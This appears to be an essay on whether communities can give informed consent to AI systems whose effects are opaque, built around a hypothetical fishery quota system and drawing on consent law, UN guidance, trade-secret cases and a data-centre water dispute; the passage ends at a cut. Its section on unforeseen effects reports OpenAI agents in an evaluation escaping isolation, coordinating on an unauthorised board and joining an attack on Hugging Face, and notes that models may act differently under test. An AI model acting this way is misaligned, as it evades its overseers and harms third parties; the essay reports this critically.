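# Informed Consent to AI Systems Whose Effects Are Uncertain or Opaque

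## What "informed" requires of individual and collective consent

Informed consent is agreement to another party's proposed action, given freely and with adequate knowledge of what the action involves. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol people in a trial. Human rights bodies apply a collective form to Indigenous peoples, called free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Under FPIC, a people may give or withhold agreement to measures that affect it, in advance and without coercion. The requirement is recent. An ancient Hippocratic text told physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent came to dominate clinical practice only in the twentieth century. In research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent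 essential.

The informed condition requires that people who consent have adequate information about what they are consenting to. It developed around cases in which the proposer, whoever seeks the consent (a developer, a company, a state body), knows more than the people being asked. The condition is harder to apply to AI because developers often cannot say what a system will do in a new place or explain why it produced a particular output.

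In a hypothetical case, a coastal people governs its own fishery, and an outside company asks it to accept an AI system that would make 20,000 decisions a year about how much individual boats may catch. The company would update the system every quarter. It can describe the software and the data, but it cannot promise how next spring's version will treat a small boat after a bad winter.

The proposer might also be an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one. An agent running the company's side of the fishery could ask the people to consent to one of its own actions, such as closing a fishing ground for a month. They would then depend on the agent for the information they need to judge its conduct.

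### What consent makes permissible

Consent turns an act that would otherwise wrong someone into one that does not. Without it, a surgeon's incision is an assault. Philosophers usually picture a boundary around each person, which Tom Dougherty calls a "perimeter of rights" against interference. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* explains that, on his view, consent removes this protection for a specific act and leaves it in place for everything else. *Advance research directives* adds that when A consents to B's doing something, a bystander C loses any duty or right to stop B. If the coastal people admits the company's system, a neighbouring community or sympathetic official who would have been right to block it may no longer be right to do so.

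When a people consents to an AI system, what exactly has it agreed to? In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of consent, A consents to B's doing φ to A under a certain description of φ. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

The description people consent to is usually easy to settle for a surgical procedure, but not for software that changes every three months. "A computer will set the quotas" covers every future version, but the fishers learn almost nothing from it. They learn much more from "This version, trained on these catch records, will set quotas for these four species", but that description goes out of date at the first update, after about 5,000 decisions. Neither description is dishonest, but consenting to the first comes close to what bioethicists call carte blanche, general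 consent to whatever the other party thinks fit, which they usually disapprove of.

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, holds that a people must have the chance to consent to each relevant aspect of a project. A general statement that does not acknowledge the project's phases, or its entire scope or impact, is not enough. Under the United Nations' *Report of the International Workshop on Methodologies* (2005), consent to an agreement means what the Indigenous people reasonably understood it to mean. So if the fishers took "setting quotas" to mean dividing up an agreed total, and a later version starts to alter the total itself, the company cannot justify the change by pointing to its own broad wording. The rule puts the risk of vagueness on the party that drafted the description,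 which seems right, since that party could have been clearer.

### Telling people and their understanding

To give informed consent, a person must have the capacity to decide, receive and understand the relevant information, decide voluntarily, and express agreement, whether by signing a form or holding out an arm for a needle. The terms of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) only partly match these elements. "Free" corresponds to voluntariness, "prior" adds a requirement about timing, and the question of which institution may speak for the people replaces that of individual capacity.

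Disclosing information does not ensure that people understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "therapeutic misconception", in which participants in a trial overestimate its benefits to them and underestimate its risks, partly because they do not understand that the trial exists to produce knowledge. This happens even after researchers explain it plainly. Fuller disclosure can reduce understanding, because a form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to follow.

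Philosophers disagree about whether consent needs disclosure or comprehension. On one view, the purpose of disclosure is comprehension, so a patient who is a physician specialising in her own disease does not need the leaflet, because she already understands what it contains. Others hold that a proposer need only give people a fair opportunity to understand, and that consent stays valid if they fail to use it. Still others think people can validly consent with a poor understanding, provided they know it is poor and take that into account when deciding. *Contentment is not consent* reports a stricter view from Dougherty, who holds that valid consent requires a sufficiently good position from which to decide, and that this means having understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. He calls valid consent "impossible" where patient and medic share no language, even if both have goodwill.

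The UN texts call for both elements. The 2005 workshop said information should be in a language that the people will fully understand and in a format that takes account of oral traditions. The 2018 study adds that the people's own institutions should have the resources to meet technical challenges. In the fishery case, besides a translated manual, the people need someone working for them, not the company, who can read an evaluation of the system and say what is missing from it.

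Ordinary judgements about consent seem to come in degrees. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether a woman had validly agreed to give her eggs to research. The average was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87, still above the midpoint, when she had received none. The survey concerned one woman's donation of eggs she was not going to use, so it is weak evidence about a livelihood that a whole community shares, but it does suggest that people treat information as strengthening consent and not only as a requirement for it.

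### How much a proposer must disclose

Nobody can disclose everything, so courts have used two main standards to decide what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires what doctors customarily disclose, while the patient-centred standard requires what a patient would find material, that is, significant for the decision.

In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington moved from a professional standard of disclosure to one based on the patient's needs. The judges doubted that any real professional custom about disclosure existed, and feared that courts would mistake a general habit of silence for one. Their deeper objection was that a professional standard lets doctors decide what to reveal, when the duty is meant to bind them. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor has reason to think is the patient's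 position, would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead. Even a very small chance of death can be material. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

The UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-person test more than forty years later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of about 9 to 10 per cent that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. She had a policy of not mentioning the risk because she thought that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The court rejected this reasoning and held that patients are entitled to facts that would change most patients' decisions. It also added a second test, under which a risk is material if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular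 patient would care about it.

Three of the court's remarks apply easily to technology. First, whether a risk is material cannot be reduced to percentages, because it depends on what the harm would do to the particular person's life and on what the alternatives are. Second, the duty to inform requires dialogue. Third, a doctor does not fulfill that duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. A company that gave the coastal people a 200-page technical report would fail by this standard, even if the report were entirely accurate.

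Judges kept part of the old standard in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), which concerned how far a doctor must tell patients about treatments other than the recommended one. They held that professional practice still determines which alternatives are reasonable and so must be mentioned, according to *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. Applied to the fishery, that rule would let AI engineers decide whether a simple published formula, or a quota board of local skippers, was worth mentioning. On FPIC, by contrast, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reads the duty to "consult and cooperate" as allowing a people to put forward a different proposal or model of its own.

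The professional and patient-centred disclosure standards both assume that somebody already knows the dangers. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* observed that ordinarily only the physician is in a position to identify the particular dangers. Both standards are ways of choosing which known dangers to disclose. They give little guidance when a proposer knows of few dangers because nobody knows much yet.

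### Consent that a people holds

Medical consent protects one person's body and, on the most influential account, that person's autonomy. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples instead grounds free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in two other rights. One is the right of peoples to self-determination, which came out of decolonisation and which the two main international human rights covenants guarantee. The other is the right to be free from racial discrimination. States had long justified taking Indigenous land with doctrines that treated its inhabitants as incapable of owning it or of deciding their own future. On this account, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, applied existing rights to peoples who had been denied them, rather than creating a new one.

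Agreement on this foundation came gradually. At the 2005 workshop, attended by 67 experts and observers, "many participants" thought FPIC was integral to self-determination, while some thought it might be a procedural right, a way to put other rights into effect. The 2018 study is firmer, though it says it is neither exhaustive nor definitive.

Because FPIC safeguards collective rights, the Expert Mechanism concludes that individual members of a community can neither hold it nor exercise it. The rule also has a practical basis, since land, fishing grounds and institutions belong to the group, and a proposer who could buy agreement household by household could break them up without ever dealing with the whole group. In the fishery, the company would not have consent even if every skipper tapped "accept" on a phone. It has to seek consent from the body the people recognises as its representative,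 following the people's own procedures. Leaders may speak for boat owners and forget the crews, or the women who process the catch, which is why the UN texts ask for the representation of women and young people. But the texts leave it to the people to choose who represents it, and a company that looked for a more favourable committee would undermine any consent it got.

Does FPIC then give a people a veto? States and companies have often resisted the idea. At the time of the 2005 workshop the World Bank was about to adopt a policy of free, prior and informed *consultation*, which keeps the adjectives and changes the noun. The workshop's own text is cautious and says only that the process "may include the option of withholding consent". The Expert Mechanism dislikes the word veto, which in its view detracts from the legitimacy of the whole concept, but it does not treat a refusal as mere advice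 either. Its position has several parts:

- If a measure is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources, consent is required. For lesser effects the degree of participation owed slides with the stakes.
- A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and can expect challenges in court.
- The state must show that overriding the refusal is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Commercial gain and public revenue do not count as valid objectives.

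According to the study, Canada's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014). Once a people has established its right to control land, the government may override its refusal only for a compelling and substantial objective, after proper consultation, and without substantially depriving future generations of the benefit of the land. The Constitutional Court of Colombia has ruled that consent is mandatory in certain situations, including displacement and the storage of toxic waste.

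This right is closer to a veto than to a right to be consulted, because a state may override it only on these narrow grounds. The result for the fishery is fairly clear. A system that decides who may fish, and how much, directly affects the people's way of life, so its use requires their consent. The company's revenue could not justify an override. The imminent collapse of a fish stock might, but the state would have to show that this system was needed to prevent it and that no less intrusive measure would work.

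### The seven items of information

Paragraph 46 of the United Nations workshop report lists seven items that "informed" should cover at a minimum. The table applies them to the fishery and marks which ones require the proposer to make a prediction.

| Item | In the fishery | Does it presuppose a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project | A learning system, 20,000 decisions a year, quarterly updates; whether the people could later return to its own way of setting quotas | Reversibility does. The other four describe a plan, as far as the plan stays fixed |
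| (b) Reasons or purposes | What the company wants: fees, catch data, a showcase for other customers | No |
| (c) Duration | The length of the contract | No, although effects may outlast it |
| (d) Areas that will be affected | The grounds under quota, and any others to which boats move in response | Yes |
| (e) Preliminary assessment of likely economic, social, cultural and environmental impact, with potential risks and benefit-sharing | Incomes, debts between families, who teaches whom to fish, the state of the stocks | Yes, throughout |
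| (f) Personnel likely to be involved | Engineers, local staff, outside contractors | Only about staffing |
| (g) Procedures the project may entail | Data collection, inspections, appeals, emergency shutdown | Partly, since some procedures depend on what goes wrong |

Reversibility, which item (a) lists between pace and scope, may be the hardest thing on the list. The company could truthfully call the project fully reversible if that meant only that it can switch the software off in an afternoon. But an overfished stock may take years to recover, and if the machine sets quotas for a decade, the older skippers who used to set them by judgement and argument will have retired without passing the skill on. To say whether the project is reversible, the company has to predict how it will change the fishery and the community.

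Item (e) is entirely a forecast, and its wording shows that the drafters knew such forecasts are rough. They asked for a "preliminary" assessment of "likely" impact, in a context that respects the precautionary principle, broadly the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious harm. The company can mostly answer the other items because they concern its own intentions. Even if it is entirely open about (b), (c) and (f), the people may still not know what will happen to them.

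The list also omits the alternatives to the project and what is likely to happen without it. The court in *Canterbury* required a doctor to discuss both.

Paragraph 22 of the 2018 study restates the list and demands more. Information should be sufficient in quantity and quality, objective, accurate, clear and understandable. The paragraph keeps the wording of item (a), including reversibility, and asks for the reasons, the affected areas, the impact assessments and the arrangements for compensation or sharing benefits. It also asks for "all the potential harm and impacts that could result from the proposed activity", a phrase with no counterpart in the 2005 text. A competent consultant can deliver a preliminary assessment of likely effects by a deadline, but "all the potential harm" has no obvious stopping point, and the study does not supply one.

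### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

How far anyone can meet that demand depends on how much forecasters know. The easiest case is what decision theorists call *risk*, where people can list the possible outcomes and confidently give each a probability. Montgomery faced risk in this sense, because obstetricians had seen enough births to put the chance of the baby's shoulders sticking at about one in ten, and the chance of a particular nerve injury to the baby at about one in 500.

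Suppose the company had equally good figures, and the system sets a seriously wrong quota in 0.5 per cent of decisions. The people could then expect 20,000 × 0.005 = 100 wrong quotas a year, and could ask who would bear them. A risk that seems negligible in one decision can be material across 20,000. If one decision in 100,000 leads to a disastrous error, such as opening a spawning ground, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 18 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because one model makes all the decisions. A fault that appears once is likely to appear again wherever conditions are similar, so the harm may come in clusters, with many quiet years and one very bad one.

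*Deep uncertainty* means that the possible outcomes, their probabilities or both cannot be specified with confidence. The company may know that the system can set wrong quotas but have no good estimate of how often it would do so on this coast. If the company can defend only a range of 0.1 to 5 per cent, the people would face anywhere between 20 and 1,000 wrong quotas a year, with no sound reason to plan for one number over another. Updates make this harder, because an error rate measured in spring applies to a version that the company will have replaced by summer.

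*Ignorance* is the extreme case, in which nobody has listed an outcome as possible. Examples can only be given afterwards, because naming an outcome puts it on the list. Ignorance also depends on who is making the list. Fishers may foresee at once that a quota fixed per boat will break an arrangement under which two families share a mooring and a crew, while the company's engineers have never heard of such arrangements. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples similarly says of projects in general that Indigenous peoples may identify harms that are not clear to the state or the proponent. A good consent process can therefore reduce the company's ignorance before anyone runs a test, provided the company listens early enough to change the design.

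Under risk, a proposer can disclose "all the potential harm" in a long document that lists each harm with its probability. Under deep uncertainty, the same document would give ranges or leave the probabilities blank. Under ignorance, the proposer can meet the requirement only if it covers the harms they know of or could reasonably foresee, rather than every harm that could occur. This is close to the approach in *Canterbury v Spence*, where the court rejected "full" disclosure as unrealistic and judged doctors by foresight rather than hindsight.

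Medical ethics has mostly settled for the softer reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists think a patient can still give informed consent when side effects are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. But a volunteer in an early drug trial accepts unknown effects on her own body, while the coastal people's council, when it accepts unknown effects on the fishery, also does so for the families who argued against the system and for children who will depend on whatever fish are left.

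## Information that is withheld and effects that nobody can predict

Before the coastal people's council accepts unknown effects on behalf of everyone else, it has good reason to ask why they are unknown. The company may know the effects and not disclose them, or it may never have investigated them. It may hand over all the information it has, but in a form that neither the people nor its own engineers can interpret. Or the facts may not exist yet, because they depend on what happens once boats start fishing under the system. The council is equally uninformed in each case, but different parties are at fault, and a remedy for one kind of ignorance may not work for another.

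| Reason | Example in the fishery | Who is responsible | What would supply the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | Results from another port that already uses the system, which the company calls a trade secret | The company, and any official who helps to keep the secret | Compelled disclosure or a confidential audit |
| Uninvestigated effects | Whether a quota for each boat would break up families who share a crew | The company, and a regulator that lets it proceed without a study | A duty to investigate before asking for consent |
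| Opacity | Why the system cut one boat's quota by a third in March | The company, which chose a model that it cannot explain | An explanation, if there is one, and advisers who work for the people |
| Genuine unpredictability | Whether young people will still want to fish after ten years of machine-set quotas | Nobody, unless the company claims to know | Nothing before deployment |

Compelled disclosure means a court or regulator orders the company to hand over the information it is withholding. In a confidential audit, an outside examiner reads the code and the test results, promises not to publish them, and tells the people her conclusions. The company keeps its secret, but the people have to take the examiner's word, so it matters who chooses and pays her.

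A duty to investigate can be enforced. Grist reports that in 2024 an environmental tribunal in Chile suspended construction of a Google data centre in Santiago because the project's environmental impact had not been properly considered. Someone had to assess that impact, but Google did not have to reveal a secret.

An AI system can be opaque because the information about it is too technical for most people, or because nobody can explain its decisions. If a statistician can understand a long technical evaluation, an independent adviser can explain it to the people affected. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, has produced explanatory material of this kind for tribal leaders on the effects of very large data centres, according to Grist. But if nobody can say why the model cut a particular boat's quota, an adviser can only confirm this. The company would then have to switch to a method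 it can explain, or ask the people to accept decisions without reasons.

### Trade secrets in court

In two American cases, judges had to decide how much a person must be able to check before officials may act on a calculation that a company keeps secret. The cases concerned due process rather than consent. Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. But a community deciding whether to allow a system that makes such calculations faces much the same problem.

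Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven it in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge had a report with scores from Northpointe's COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing an offender's history with data on a larger group. Loomis scored high on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how the program weighed each factor or arrived at a score.

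In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as how many times police had arrested him. The judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the COMPAS scores. The court allowed judges to consider the scores as long as the scores do not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Any report containing them must carry written warnings, including one that the method is secret.

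The argument about the 21 answers is weak. The report listed 12 previous arrests for Loomis. If the program gave arrests twice as much weight as it should, he could confirm that number without discovering the error.

Wisconsin had also neglected to complete a study of whether COMPAS scores were accurate for its own population, although New York and other states had done such studies for theirs. Northpointe's trade secret did not excuse this, because such a study compares the scores with what offenders later did and doesn't require access to the code.

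The justices did not understand the program either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court declined it over her dissent.

The secrecy went further in Houston. From 2011 to 2015 the city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The district still aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by those scores.

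In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district admitted that mistakes could occur and that it would not promptly correct them. To correct one teacher's data, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change other teachers' ratings. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score therefore needed the data behind all the others.

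The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over urine tests they could not repeat because the samples no longer existed. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." He did not order SAS to publish anything.

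His ruling let the due process claim go forward and dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that using the scores was irrational. The district settled before a final judgment. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

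The teachers succeeded where Loomis failed mainly because officials relied more on the software in their case. Wisconsin's justices accepted that the judge had based Loomis's sentence on other grounds. In Houston, the district had made low scores a reason for dismissal, and Smith did not believe that a hearing officer would feel free to disregard them.

The fishery is closer to Houston, since the system would set the quotas rather than advise the people who set them. On Smith's reasoning, the company could keep its code secret, but it could not expect anyone to live under decisions that nobody outside the company can check. The constitutional rule binds only public bodies, so for a private company the principle would have to come from the people's own terms or from the state's duties towards them. An auditor would need the records of the whole fleet as well as the code, because quotas divide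 a shared total and an error in one boat's record changes what is left for the rest.

### The water figures for Project Jupiter

Information can also be missing when a proposer publishes many figures. Oracle is building Project Jupiter, a data centre campus on 1,400 acres of desert in southern New Mexico, with OpenAI as the expected tenant. The case is useful because the dispute is about an ordinary quantity, the amount of water the site will use in a region where farmers already don't have enough.

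The Truthout opinion piece *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers* contrasts Oracle's forecast of 11 million gallons for an initial fill and 168,000 gallons a year afterwards with Congresswoman Melanie Stansbury's figure of "over a million gallons a day". It criticizes the company and state officials for not reconciling the two. The records show that much of the gap arises because the published figures measure different things.

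| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 gallons a day on average | Drinking water, mostly for kitchens and restrooms | The developers' agreement with the county, and Oracle |
| Nearly 1 million gallons a day | The needs of two gas-fired power plants that Oracle later dropped | A conversation between a lawyer for the project and the state engineer's office |
| About 11 million gallons once, then 168,000 a year | Filling and topping up the cooling and fuel cell systems | Oracle |
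| About 782 million gallons a year | The most that the existing water right allows | State documents cited by Stansbury |
| 197 million gallons by September 2026 | Construction so far | The state engineer |

The million-gallon figure has the weakest sourcing, although it came from a public office. Haussamen (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters* that the state engineer's office estimated the need at almost 50 times what the developers had disclosed. Two days later, in *Project Jupiter will use more water than previously disclosed*, Haussamen (2026) traced the number to "an informal conversation" in February. The office had not requested or received any documents. Oracle confirmed that it planned to cool the power plants with non-potable water but did not say how much.

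Oracle then replaced the gas turbines with fuel cells, which use far less water, according to KPBS's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026). So the figure probably describes the old plan. nm.news reported that Stansbury's office was still using it after the switch.

Oracle's numbers are consistent but narrow. Oracle's *The Facts About Project Jupiter Water Usage* (2026), from June, gives the 11 million gallons. Oracle's *Project Jupiter’s Water Use* (2026), from August, breaks this down into about 2.5 million gallons for each of four buildings and 960,000 for the fuel cells, or 10.96 million in total. In June Oracle also compared the site's use, averaged over 15 years, to that of nine American households. That is roughly 900,000 gallons a year, and it counts only non-potable water for the cooling and fuel cell systems.

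The comparison leaves out drinking water, which Oracle's *Project Jupiter Water Facts* (April 2026) puts at 20,000 gallons a day, or 7.3 million a year. That is about eight times the amount in the comparison. It also leaves out construction. Boise State Public Radio's *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reported the state engineer's count of 197 million gallons, which is about 18 times the initial fill. A resident who read only about the nine households would underestimate how much water the project takes, even though that figure is accurate.

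In September 2025 the county's elected commissioners approved an agreement that limited daily operational use to an average of 20,000 gallons, and authorised their chairman to finalise it. By the time the chairman signed it, Haussamen found, the document had grown from 359 pages to 1,583 and the limit applied only to "potable" water. In December two commissioners, one of them the chairman, insisted that the limit covered the whole campus, including its power plants. Under the UN workshop's rule of reasonable understanding, the narrower wording would not bind a community that had understood the limit to be broader, though ordinary contract law is more likely to enforce that wording.

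Official filings could largely settle questions about Project Jupiter's water use during construction, but they offer little to check for the decades of operation. Boise State Public Radio's *In New Mexico, massive Project Jupiter data center faces criticism over water* (2026) reported that, according to Stansbury, the state engineer's office had confirmed to her that nobody had filed permits for the project's long-term water needs. The water comes from a nearby sod farm with an existing water right. The state engineer's office had no copy of the farm's contract with the developers, and when Haussamen asked about it, an official of the company that owns the farm said he was not at liberty to talk.

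State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson told KPBS that the project only puts an existing water right to a new use and takes nothing from farmers. Her argument concerns the legal limit on water use, which is high. Residents have only Oracle's forecast of how much water the project will use within that limit.

Opponents have had little more success in court. In August 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused an air quality hearing and some of the water for construction, then lifted both pauses on 17 September without giving reasons. The project faced another permitting delay in October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

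One gap came from a lack of consultation, not from secrecy. Ysleta del Sur Pueblo, a Native community across the state line in Texas, lies on the same stretch of the Rio Grande as the site. The general counsel of New Mexico's Interstate Stream Commission told Truthout that the commission had not been in contact with the Pueblo, but "would not expect" the project to affect it. She may be right about the hydrology, but the effect on the Pueblo has not been investigated, and the commission reached its view without asking the people who might have known of a reason to doubt it.

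Part of the confusion arose because Oracle improved its plan by dropping the turbines that critics had objected to, which made its earlier figures wrong. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026), Julia Robin, who heads infrastructure planning at Oracle, calls it a "fair question" why residents should believe a company whose story has changed. Still, engineers can calculate what a cooling system needs. When KPBS reported in June that no one was certain how much water the site would use, the uncertainty came from changing designs, private contracts and missing filings, not from anything unknowable about AI.

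### What developers fail to foresee

Some effects remain unknown despite serious efforts to discover them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported the following month that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

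OpenAI plainly did not foresee this, but a reviewer with enough time and a brief to look for trouble might have asked what the agents would do if they found a way to communicate. In that case, the effect would be better described as "uninvestigated" than as unpredictable. A developer's surprise does not show that nobody could have predicted an effect, so the incident is better evidence for distrusting a developer's assurances than for the view that AI systems are unpredictable in principle.

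Even specialists find it difficult to measure what an AI model can do. In June 2026 METR published three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that none of them was robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR was trying to measure an existing model's performance on set tasks, which is much easier than forecasting how a future version will affect a fishing village. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

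Flexible systems make informed consent harder because nobody can list their outputs in advance. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks. The model trained on her recordings could later produce a political endorsement or financial advice in her voice. Further training can also change the model after she has agreed. The paper is about personal data, where one party can at least promise not to use the voice for politics. A quota system's narrower range of outputs is easier to list, but its consequences are not.

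### Why social effects are harder still

Obstetricians could estimate Nadine Montgomery's risk from many births, but the coastal people has only one fishery. Even if the company has run its system in a dozen other ports, those ports have different species, markets and family arrangements, and the company could learn little from a dozen cases about a harm that occurs in one port in fifty.

People also change what they do once a system is in place. If the fishers learn that next year's quotas depend on this year's catch, some will fish harder now to protect their share. Skippers may register one boat as two, or stop reporting fish they throw back. The company would then have to predict these reactions, which depend on what people expect the system to do.

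The Houston case offers a possible example. The district judged its principals partly on whether enough low-scoring teachers left. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom practice to the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found the facts in dispute. If the allegation was right, the classroom ratings looked like a separate judgment of each teacher but only repeated the scores. Nobody could have discovered that by testing the software, because the pressure came from the targets the district had based on its scores.

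Updates make this worse because, after the first year, the catch records reflect the quotas the system imposed. A boat with a small quota lands few fish, and a new version trained on those records may predict that the boat needs only a small quota. The Wisconsin justices warned of a milder form of this problem when they said that risk assessment tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

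Other systems would also be operating on the coast. Suppose a fish buyer sets prices with one program, an insurer sets premiums with another, and the neighbouring port adopts its own quota system. If each of the four systems is updated once a quarter, on different dates, the combination changes 16 times a year, or about every 23 days. A careful study of how they behave together would be out of date before anyone finished writing it up. The people might notice only that small boats were getting smaller quotas, lower prices and higher insurance premiums in the same month, and no single company could tell them why.

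Some social effects can still be foreseen, and their direction is often easier to forecast than their size. An experienced skipper can probably tell which boats could not survive two poor years in a row, even though nobody can predict how many young people will leave fishing.

### When "unpredictable" is an excuse

Developers have a motive to stretch the word. A study costs money and may bring bad news. If a company can simply tell a community that the effects are unpredictable and go on to ask for its consent, it does better by not looking. Calling a known result unpredictable is worse, and a community without access to the company's files will find it hard to catch. Yet the Hugging Face incident suggests that developers are sometimes sincerely ignorant, so the council cannot treat every such claim as a lie. It can ask questions that an honest developer could answer and an evasive one would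 find awkward:

- What have you already measured, here or anywhere else, and who may see the results?
- What would it take to find out, in money and months, and who decided against it?
- What did you predict before your last deployment, and what happened?
- What have you told your insurers, investors and lawyers about this risk?
- If our adviser signed a confidentiality agreement, what could she examine, and could she run the system herself?
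- Which of these unknowns result from your own choices, and what would it cost you to choose differently?

The question about insurers is useful because a company often has to quantify a danger for somebody. If it has capped its liability for wrong quotas, it probably had some estimate of how large the losses might be. The estimate may be poor, but the people are entitled to know that it exists. It is also useful to learn that a company never made predictions about its earlier deployments, because then there is no record by which to judge its forecasts.

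Suppose the company has told the council, "We cannot predict how the system will affect small boats." When the council questions the company, it learns that this statement covers several different things. The company has figures from another port, where boats under ten metres lost 12 per cent of their quota in the first year, but it did not mention them because its contract with that port is confidential. It has never run the current version on the coastal people's own catch records from the past ten years, which would take six weeks. Its engineers cannot explain why the model treats two similar boats differently, though they could replace that part of the model with a published formula that would be somewhat less accurate.

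The company also does not know how next spring's version will behave, because nobody has built it. The company created this uncertainty by deciding to update every quarter. It could keep one version for a year, or let the people examine the new version before it takes effect. A party can therefore be responsible for an unknown it chose to create, even when research could not remove it today.

However honest and diligent the company was, it could not tell the council everything. It cannot know whether families will keep sharing crews once a machine determines what each boat may land, or whether the neighbouring port will respond by adopting its own system.

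## The view that unpredictable effects make informed consent impossible

If the company cannot tell the council everything, perhaps the council cannot consent at all. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes this view of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In podcast remarks that shanzson transcribed in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, he says that people must comprehend what they are consenting to, and that they cannot do so if a system is unexplainable and unpredictable. He concludes that "it's impossible to get consent by definition". His reasoning depends only on whether people can foresee a system's effects, so it could also apply to a far less capable system, such as the quota system.

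### The argument from description

The strongest version of this view starts from the point that people consent to an act under a certain description of it:

1. Consent authorises only what the person consenting can grasp under some description.
2. The most important effects of the system fall under no description that anyone can give today.
3. So consent given today does not reach those effects.

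The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on what counts as "some description." Anyone can grasp the description "whatever the system does to the fishery," so if it counts, premise 2 is false. To exclude it, a defender has to require a description informative enough for the people to tell a future they would accept from one they would refuse. Premise 2 then looks true of some effects, but premise 1 becomes much more demanding. A man who lets a physician examine him for cancer needs to know what kind of touch he is agreeing to, but it doesn't follow that he needs to know everything that will result from it.

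The defender can reply that in the fishery, the effects are what most need to be understood. The company is proposing to change who fishes and how much, and a community that understood the software but not these changes would have missed the more important part of the proposal. This reply is persuasive for direct effects, such as how the system treats small boats after a bad winter. It is less persuasive for remote effects, such as whether young people will still want to fish in ten years, because hardly any decision could be made with informed consent if people had to foresee effects like these.

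The argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because only effects that really are unpredictable support premise 2. The company could disclose the results from another port that it keeps secret, and it could find out what the six-week study would show. If the council consents without that information, its consent is defective because the company failed to disclose or investigate, not because informed consent was impossible.

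Even then, people can often say what kind of thing might happen without knowing the details. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* argues that researchers cannot list every future use of leftover samples from medical studies, but they can anticipate the sensitive ones, such as work on human cloning, and let participants opt out. The coastal people could likewise forbid any version that changes the total catch, without knowing what later versions will look like. This rule would limit what the company may do with the system, but not how families respond to it.

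### Scope, time and autonomy

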